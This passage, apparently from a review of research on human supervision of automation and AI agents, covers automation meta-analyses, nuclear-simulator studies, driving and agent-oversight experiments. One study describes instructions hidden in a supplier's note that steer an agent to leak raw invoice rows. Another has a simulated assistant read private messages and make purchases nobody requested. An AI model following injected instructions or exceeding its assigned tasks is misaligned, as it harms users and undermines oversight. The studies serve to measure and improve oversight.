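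The analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. For example, a medical system that recommends a treatment ranks above one that only diagnoses. The method can't rank a lot of help at an early stage against a little help at a late one, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

The analysts then ranked the conditions by their results, giving two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well this ranking matched the ranking by degree of automation. Tau is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. If people do best with high automation, and low automation and manual work are tied, tau is 0.82 regardless of the size of high automation's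 advantage.

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if automation had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The benefit in normal operation is well supported. The evidence of harm after a failure comes from fewer studies, but the pattern was fairly consistent. In eight of the nine studies that measured both, more automation was associated with better results in normal operation than after a failure. The ninth found no relationship between the amount of automation and results in either condition.

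The evidence that more automation lowers workload is weaker than the published p-value of 0.056 implies. The test statistic printed beside it (t = −1.284, from 12 studies) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. The results were also inconsistent, with six studies finding lower workload with more automation, four finding no difference, and two finding much higher workload.

The result for situation awareness is borderline, and the analysts used two quite different measures of it. Some studies asked participants what was happening in the simulation. Others counted errors, such as following wrong advice, which the analysts took as signs that participants had lost track of what was happening. The second measure overlaps with the failures that a loss of awareness is supposed to explain.

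Since all the figures are based on ranks, they show how consistently automation helped or hurt but not by how much. A designer can't use them to work out whether faster booking on most days is worth worse recovery on a bad day. The meta-analysis did give evidence against the popular rule of thumb that medium automation is best, because it found no level up to which automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

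### The boundary between analysing and choosing

The analysts also found that the trade-off was worse in six experiments where some participants had a machine that only gathered or analysed information and others had one that also selected an action. In these experiments, the average correlation between automation and normal performance was 0.68. The correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.337 across all the studies.

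The proposed explanation is that choosing an action makes people think about the situation, so they understand it better when they suddenly have to take over. They can skip that thinking if the machine chooses.

This finding has influenced a lot of design advice, but the −0.90 comes from only two related experiments. According to the meta-analysis's table of individual results, only those two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure. Both came from the same Berlin laboratory, and two people who worked on them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The result needs replication elsewhere before designers can treat the boundary as a general law.

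An experiment on weapon release had a similar result. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot kept final control over firing. Participants responded faster on a monitoring measure under partial automation than under full automation, and on this basis the paper recommends that pilots keep direct control of weapon release. The experiment shows an advantage in leaving the last step to a person, but it doesn't show that people recover better after the automation fails.

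If the boundary is real, approval prompts pose a problem because they fall on the far side of it. A booking agent that shows one flight and a "Buy" button has already chosen the flight, and the parent only reviews that choice. To stay on the near side, the agent would have to compare several flights by price, arrival time and baggage allowance, preselect none of them, and let the parent pick.

That takes longer, and the same meta-analysis suggests that the parent would do somewhat worse on ordinary days. It would make sense to ask for a real choice only where the parent might later have to sort out a problem alone. That includes the flights, because a missed connection in Madrid would leave the parent dealing with the airline's desk, but probably not the seats.

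### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the experiments tested anyone else. Two of these tested military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and one on a futuristic task that their experience only partly covered. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

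Of the four studies, only the one of pilots showed the expected benefit in normal operation. Only the study of controllers measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no relationship between that performance and the degree of automation. The meta-analysis reported that expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but it included only one study of recovery with expert participants, so it could hardly have detected a difference.

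*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalysed four simulator studies of nuclear power plants. The most important took place in 2002 in a full-scale control-room simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Eight crews of licensed operators used a computerised procedure, essentially an interactive checklist, to test the plant's pressure-relief system. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual, and in every scenario a valve stuck open.

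More automation did not significantly affect how quickly the crews responded, how well they handled the fault or how heavy they found the workload. Their situation awareness scores rose rather than fell (p = 0.05). The trend across the four conditions accounted for 30% of the relevant variation in those scores, a large effect.

With more automation, however, the operators themselves reported worse cooperation with the system and more of the difficulties researchers associate with being "out of the loop", or losing touch with what a machine is doing. The degree of automation accounted for 41% of the relevant variation in the cooperation ratings and 20% in the out-of-the-loop ratings.

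In another 2002 experiment, in a French simulator, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014) but had no effect on fault handling, situation awareness or workload. This is weaker evidence about experts because the slides describe the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another. The participants also worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures.

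In a 2009 study, automation did almost all the work of taking a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched scores, video, simulator logs and interviews for signs that operators had lost track of what was happening. They flagged 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators appeared to be in the loop. After nuclear experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected problems had not occurred. The study had no condition with less automation, so it shows that expert operators can stay involved with a highly automated plant, but not whether they would have done better with a less automated one.

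In the fourth study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by measuring which automatic devices were active and for how long, but almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. Researchers can automate a laboratory task in distinct steps, but a real plant runs interlocks, controllers and protection systems together and may have no single degree of automation to vary.

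### Was it a fair test?

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues welcome the use of professional operators but argue that the 2002 Halden study can't refute the trade-off. Their most basic objection is that the valve failed but the automation, a computerised checklist, kept working. A working checklist should help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a more automated one might help more. The study could have tested the lumberjack effect only if the checklist itself had crashed or recommended a wrong step.

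They also object to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators judged which plant measurements had been important. An operator with good general knowledge of the plant could answer correctly without having known during the fault whether a particular valve was open. Endsley's standard test would have required operators to report the current readings while the simulation was paused.

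A standard calculation supports Wickens and colleagues on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 1.15 standard deviations or more. Researchers usually call 0.8 large, so the study could have missed a large drop in performance.

The same point helps explain why the operators' ratings seemed to contradict their performance. The published statistics suggest that the ratings came from about 22 individuals, while performance was scored for only eight crews, so the ratings had more data behind them. Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these opinions too little weight. This seems right, at least as a warning, because experienced operators who find a system hard to work with may be compensating for it successfully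 during a test of a few hours.

The trade-off applies to normal operation as well as failure. Wickens and colleagues quote a statement in the later journal article that the study didn't measure routine performance. But Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table listed a null result for routine performance, so they seem to have reclassified the measure between the table and the article.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), the two researchers answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. They still warn designers that there is little evidence for the trade-off in complex workplaces. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than saying the trade-off doesn't exist there.

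The argument reopened in 2024, when Jamieson and Skraaning published a broader paper on what counts as an automation failure and the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* invited commentaries. One leading critic who sided with Wickens nevertheless accepted the stuck valve as a realistic test, since problems with automation in real plants and aircraft often result from faults elsewhere.

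Critics added that each crew met a stuck valve four times and had probably learned to expect one after the first. The crews also had no competing tasks to distract them from the checklist, and earlier experiments had found that such tasks make the out-of-the-loop problem worse. The other studies that seemed to contradict the trade-off were small too, one with six participants and another with three in each condition. Their results tended to support the trade-off but were not statistically significant.

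Another suggestion in the exchange was to reanalyse the expert studies with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". Bayes factors can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. An ordinary non-significant result can't, which is much of the reason the dispute has lasted so long.

The commentaries also raised a criticism that applies to both sides. Participants in most experiments encounter a fixed number of failures at random moments in a single session, so they can't learn when the automation is likely to fail, as pilots and controllers do over years. People also often miss the first failure and catch later ones, so an average over many failures may hide poor performance on the first, which is the dangerous one.

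*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses on the display rather than the amount of automation. It argues that human-factors specialists should specify how an interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, both when the automation breaks and when it works as designed but still causes a safety event. The meta-analysis found no effect of display quality on the trade-off, but its analysts considered their data too thin to rule one out. The amount of automation and the quality of the display may both matter, and few experiments have varied them together.

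### From students to professionals and back

The dispute is mostly about whether results from students apply to professionals, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Nuclear operators know the plant, work in crews, have practised for emergencies and can often work out what a machine should have done. A student with a few hours' training has none of these advantages when the machine stops. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves accept that the 2014 findings may hold for simple work.

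For consumer products, this makes the student experiments more relevant than the expert ones. The parent using a booking agent is not a specialist, and neither were most of the students when they arrived. The comparison is still loose, because the students had just practised the task by hand, the experimenter had told them to watch the machine, and a failure was going to occur. The parent may not have booked a flight manually for two years and is perhaps making dinner while the agent works, so the students probably recovered from a failure better than the parent would.

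If future studies show that nuclear operators can recover from failures at any degree of automation, their training and colleagues may be the reason. A designer who keeps the automation but removes the training can't assume that operators will still recover.

Recovery depends on the task as well as the person. Most of the laboratory tasks kept changing while the participant worked out what to do, as a plant or an aircraft does. A half-finished hotel booking mostly stays as it was left. In this respect, the parent's task is more like the Halden checklist than like flying, so recovery may be easier. But if the agent has already bought non-refundable flights for the wrong week, even a parent who is skilled at taking over can't get the money back.

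### Should the user or the system change the level?

If every fixed level of automation has some drawback, changing the level during use might give people the benefits with less harm. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of adaptive automation in industry, tries to measure this effect by pooling 35 experiments from 2000 to 2025 that compared changing levels of automation with a fixed level or with manual work. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

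| Outcome | Average advantage of changing levels (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not given |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.35 means that the average person using changing automation does better than about 64% of people without it. That would be a useful gain, and the failure result suggests that putting people back in control now and then helps keep them ready. But the paper gives only approximate figures and doesn't list its 35 studies, so other researchers can't check the calculations. Only two of the studies tested manual skill after a period of changing automation. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

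The pooled figures also don't show whether the system or the user should change the level of automation, because the review includes both kinds of experiment and gives no separate averages. It does report differences among the rules systems used to change the level. Responding to signs of the user's state, such as overload, brought the largest gains. Responding to events came next, and stepping in when the user's performance fell did worst.

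Calhoun's 2021 review, which favoured adaptable automation over adaptive, addresses the question more directly but had few studies to draw on. In one that was probably typical, Sauer and colleagues (2012) compared the two under different levels of environmental stress. *Teaming with Technology* reports that under high stress, people who controlled the level of automation themselves worked more actively and felt more confident, but that under low stress, neither arrangement clearly improved performance on the main task.

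Sauer's experiments also help explain why automation that steps in after poor performance works badly. It sometimes left people more tired and anxious, and made the work feel harder, than automation that they adjusted themselves or that changed in response to an event. A person who makes a small mistake and immediately loses control to the system may take it as a reprimand. The review suggests that the system could offer help and wait for an answer. This is sensible, but the review has no pooled result for such designs, and an offer during an emergency gives the person one more thing to read.

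Giving users more control doesn't always help, either. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let people choose how much the automation explained about itself. People used the automation more accurately when it explained more, but choosing the amount themselves was no better than having a fixed setting. For a booking agent, this suggests that showing the reasons for a choice by default matters more than offering a menu of explanation levels. The same doesn't apply to how much the agent may do alone, because the parent knows things about the family's money and plans that the designer doesn't.

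### What drivers do when the car helps

Researchers have run many experiments on partly automated driving with ordinary adults. At SAE level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators, and all compared level 2 automation with manual driving. It excluded studies that gave drivers something else to do in only one condition, since that would have biased the comparison.

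Mental workload was almost identical in the two modes, differing by 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15. But with the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and mirrors and more at other things, a difference of 0.51 standard deviations. This shift in gaze appeared both on real roads and in simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in these results.

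Part of this might be harmless, because the largest increase was in glances at the instrument panel, where a supervising driver may be checking whether the system is still on. Those checks can't explain all of the change, though, since drivers also looked more at things unrelated to driving (0.40 standard deviations) and less at the road (0.62).

Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers get bored and look for something to do until the drive is about as demanding as they like. This would explain how workload stays the same while attention wanders. In five of the studies, drivers had a secondary task in both modes, and they rated manual driving as harder by 0.58 standard deviations. In studies with no such task, the ratings barely differed. Automation seems to free some capacity, which drivers seem to use for something other than supervising.

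This is a different interface problem from the one in the nuclear simulator, where the Halden operators were busy with a procedure and had little reason to look elsewhere. A level 2 driver may have nothing to do for twenty minutes and then have a second or two to react. Low workload isn't a sufficient design goal here, because the driver may use the spare attention to read messages. The meta-analysis measured where people looked, not how often they crashed, so it doesn't show how much risk the extra glances add.

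Evidence on phones, radios and other distractions is less consistent. Drivers turned to them slightly more with the automation on, by 0.28 standard deviations overall. The difference was 0.76 in the three simulator samples, but only 0.11 and not significant on real roads. There were also signs of publication bias. People in a simulator may pick up a phone more readily because there is no danger of a real crash. On the other hand, nearly all the road studies had an experimenter in the car, which probably discouraged some phone use.

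## Experiments on how people supervise AI agents

Someone supervising an AI agent, like someone supervising a partly automated car, has to catch the exceptions in work that is mostly fine. To help with this, designers mainly use approval prompts, traces, and plans that the user can edit before the agent starts. Researchers have tested all three, mostly since 2025, and people missed many of the mistakes with each.

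### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest of these experiments appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its programming agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, the text of one routine prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

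The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, an automatic checker that reviews each action in the user's place, blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six commands that the checker would have let through, so having a person review everything after the checker would have raised the total to 943. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

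The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no code, customers or data of their own to lose. People who think a command can only damage a practice project have little reason to read it, and developers at work may well catch more than 13.6%. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and the experiment can't show which effect was larger. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline, since it was the same at the first prompt as at the fiftieth. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

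The comparison with the checker is incomplete too, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment. A checker that blocked everything would score 100%. The company also used the result to justify a change to its own product.

In the earlier worked example, asking about a flight was never the best choice if the parent caught 25% or less of the wrong purchases. If the parent catches 13.6%, asking is worth about −0.9 when p is 0.8, while buying and doing nothing are each worth 0. If a right purchase still gains 10 and asking still subtracts 2, asking is never the best choice, however large the loss from a wrong purchase, because that loss also applies to the mistakes the parent misses. A parent looking at flights may be more or less careful than a tester looking at commands.

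### What a prompt shows and when it appears

Sometimes a careful user can't catch an agent's mistake because the approval prompt leaves out the evidence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives no sign of the problem.

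The researchers tested four prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
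| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the volunteer learned from the statement of the consequence that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement did not include whether this broke the rules.

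Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising the same information around the consequence reduced forbidden approvals by another 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the true effect could be zero. With either design, volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps.

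The better prompts also took about twice as long to read. Suppose the short prompt costs 2, as in the worked example, and the others cost more in proportion to their decision times. At p = 0.8, the short prompt and the consequence statement are then worth about the same, roughly 0.9 each, counting wrongly refused actions. The longer prompt is worth its extra time when a mistake would cost more than it does in the example, so it would suit non-refundable flights better than seat reservations.

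Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the forbidden actions, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were bad. The testers were also programming and saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to how people use agents.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extended Horvitz's kind of calculation from a single decision to a sequence of steps, to work out when users should check an agent's work. The method uses the chance that the agent gets each step right, the time a user needs to check the work and find an error, and the time the agent needs to redo everything after the error. Working backwards from the last step, it picks the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time.

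The researchers tested the calculated checkpoints with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Of the participants, 81% preferred the checkpoints. Nearly all of the time saved came from tasks with early errors, which the checkpoints shortened by about 29%. When the error came late, the checkpoints lengthened the task by 4.5%.

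Six of every seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully at each checkpoint. With a more reliable agent, checkpoints would save less time, and users might stop looking at them.

### Editing the plan before the agent starts

People may examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic reports that in real use, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its permission requests. But users can reject a plan because they changed their minds, and those who examine a plan closely may still correct it badly.

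*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can change an AI agent's plan. The researchers recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and analysed results from the 248 who remained after exclusions, mainly for failed attention checks. Participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for six tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, arranging a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. Three of the agent's initial plans had flaws and three were correct.

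One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another group could approve, comment on or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows the share of tasks that ended with the right result, overall and for the three tasks where the groups differed most clearly.

| What participants could do | All six tasks | Currency | Alarms | Japan trip |
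|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Review actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Edit the plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The overall differences were too small to be reliable, but the individual tasks help explain them. The currency plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. The task could succeed only if someone split the step, which few people did. The alarm plan was already correct, so editing could only introduce errors. The plan for Japan was also correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, which people could fix only while reviewing its actions.

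When people could edit the three correct plans, the plans' average quality scores fell from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants who edited plans or reviewed actions also found the work more demanding and felt less confident.

Editing also didn't teach people which plans to trust. He and colleagues asked participants whether each plan would lead to the right result, and counted an answer as well calibrated if someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. In all four groups, 50% or 51% of answers were well calibrated. Among people who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan. The plans looked right because they were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for.

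Today's agents plan far better than GPT-3.5, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well they perform. Better plans may make routine editing less useful, though, because a user who opens a correct plan can only leave it alone, add a new preference or make it worse. For the Lisbon trip, it would make sense to highlight the school dates and budget for the parent, and to make the agent's website search order less prominent.

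The participants also couldn't go back to the plan once the agent had started. He et al. suggest letting people fix the plan and the actions together, and showing which action each step will produce so that users can see what an edit would do before they commit to it.

### Checking the trace

A trace should let people find errors that they didn't foresee in the plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent from Microsoft, whose trace lists the plan, each action and the reasons for it, with screenshots.

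In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, collect tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong, even with a person supervising. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Half of those participants noticed, but none got the right total. Many participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

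The researchers then designed three shorter displays:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what a correct answer required, and a list of the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Participants also took longest with the specification, at about 525 seconds per task, compared with 390 for each of the other displays. Each display had its own set of tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it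 can show a sensible search without showing that the agent misread a price on a page.

In the last study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace and compared this linked display with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with each display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. When participants correctly spotted an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the linked display and 271 with the ordinary trace.

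Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that participants found 13 of the 24 errors with each display, and that the gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers than with the ordinary trace. But when participants missed an error, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants. The 95% interval for the time saving includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes it.

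The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. For the Lisbon booking, a tick beside "during the school holidays" would be useful only if software had compared the dates with the school's calendar, because a tick based on the agent's notes would repeat the agent's mistake and make it more convincing.

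*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied how a model's written reasoning affects people who can't check its answer themselves. High-school graduates, 25 in each group, saw difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants accepted 61% of the right answers when they saw only the answer, and 76% when they also saw the model's full reasoning.

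The researchers conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures don't support this well. Their accuracy scores imply that participants accepted about 53% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 55% with it. Participants who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted about 47%. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Still, a payment page could easily include the best reason not to buy the chosen flight.

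Many products show an agent's written plan beside the browser it is operating, so a user watching live has to follow both. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs, found that dividing attention this way made people less likely to notice the manipulation, increased their mental workload and left them feeling less in control. Stopping after each step may work better. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that people checked an agent's work better when they could inspect, question and redirect it at every step. But this requires the user to stay with the agent, which removes much of the benefit of delegating a long task.

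### Keeping track of several agents

Supervision gets harder when one person runs several agents for hours. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Clicking on a desk opens that agent's files and its trace, which the user can view as an activity feed, a timeline or the raw technical output. The user can interrupt the agent with a message or rewrite its task.

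Eight people answered factual questions about recorded agent runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They used AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. One participant's score of 50% with the existing dashboard accounts for part of the gain in accuracy.

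This is good evidence that a clearer layout helps people look things up, but not that they can supervise several agents at once, because the participants studied finished runs one at a time and didn't have to notice that an agent was going wrong. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study also saved time with a better display, but they didn't find more errors.

AgentGUI also includes an automatic manager, a language model that compares an agent's work with its task and sends the work back if something is missing. In a test without human supervisors, small agents had to produce 15 files from a patient's records. One audit raised one agent's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, not whether their contents were right. Still, software that finds missing files would give someone running ten agents more time to check the contents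 of the others.

### An experiment with people outside the software industry

Most of these participants knew the technology well. Everyone in the three trace studies worked for a large technology company. In the checkpoint experiment, 85% used language models at least weekly. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more elaborate tools for editing plans on 13 people from an industry research laboratory. The 20 participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of trust in a general-purpose agent, were all computer science undergraduates. People like these probably read traces more easily than a typical parent would and may know more about how agents fail.

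*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

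One group approved or refused every action. For another group, an automatic reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and sent the participant the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | User's own rules |
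|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and usually said yes when asked. They had not requested any of the actions that involved private information, so "never" would have blocked those actions without interfering with any task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a designer who relied on those reports would not have noticed the difference in protection.

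The gap between writing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between writing rules and automatic review did not. Yan first assigned people at random but later recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules, which weakens the comparison. The experiment also can't show why that group approved more, though setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

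Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of the people asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts this as overreach because nobody had requested the call, but many travellers might be glad of it. Reading private messages is harder to defend, and 74% of the rule-writers who were asked about it allowed it, compared with 35% of the people asked to approve each action.

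Yan recommends that before people choose "ask", the system show them examples of the requests they will receive and an estimate of how many. The system could also suggest narrower rules as it learns what the user approves. For instance, after a parent has allowed several messages to the same hotel, it could offer to allow messages to that hotel automatically and keep asking about messages to anyone else.

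## Experiments comparing novice and expert users

Most experiments on AI agents have tested one kind of user at a time, so they can't show whether novices and experts should see different screens. Researchers in education and medicine have more often compared people with different levels of expertise. Their results are relevant to the common design advice to keep the interface simple for novices and give experts the detail.

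### When guidance gets in the way

Guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who already know the subject, which education researchers call the expertise reversal effect. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews the experiments on it since the mid-1990s. The usual explanation is that people can only work with a few new pieces of information at once. Beginners need guidance to organise those pieces, but experts can already do this, so they waste effort reading the guidance and matching it to what they know.

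In a 1998 experiment, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller used wiring diagrams to teach electrical trainees. Inexperienced trainees learned better from diagrams that included explanatory text, while more experienced trainees learned better from the diagram alone.

*One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers from Learning and the Brain, describes a recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. The meta-analysis pooled 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Novices learned more when they had more assistance, while people with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with less assistance.

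It was the novices who needed the fuller diagram, which is nearly the opposite of the common design advice. A simple screen can still leave a beginner with no idea what to do.

The effect may not carry over directly to AI products, though. The experiments measured learning, while someone using an AI product to book a trip mostly wants the right flights. Teachers' guidance is also generally correct, while an AI system's may be wrong.

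### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well a chat window, one of the simplest interfaces, works for people without medical training. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

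The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group told to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

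When the models received the full scenario and worked alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

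Conversation transcripts show that information got lost in two places, the first of which was between the user and the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with an incomplete description, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the same brain bleed in similar words, but only one said the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

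The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users left about half of those suggestions out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant trusted the answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident".

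Comparing the users with the models alone is a little unfair to the users. The models got a complete description written by doctors, while a real patient has to work out which symptoms matter. Part of the gap therefore reflects the users' lack of medical knowledge, which any interface for the public has to make up for.

The data are from August to October 2024. Today's models are much stronger, and may ask better questions and recommend the right action more often. But the 2024 models could already identify a relevant condition almost every time, so more medical knowledge alone would have done little to improve that result.

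Doctors interview patients to fill in incomplete descriptions, and Bean and colleagues argue that medical chatbots need similar skills. Before giving any advice, an interface could ask when the pain began and how quickly it got worse, and then end by recommending one action. The experiment didn't test such a design. A booking agent could similarly ask for the children's ages and the school holiday dates, because a parent may not realise the agent needs them.

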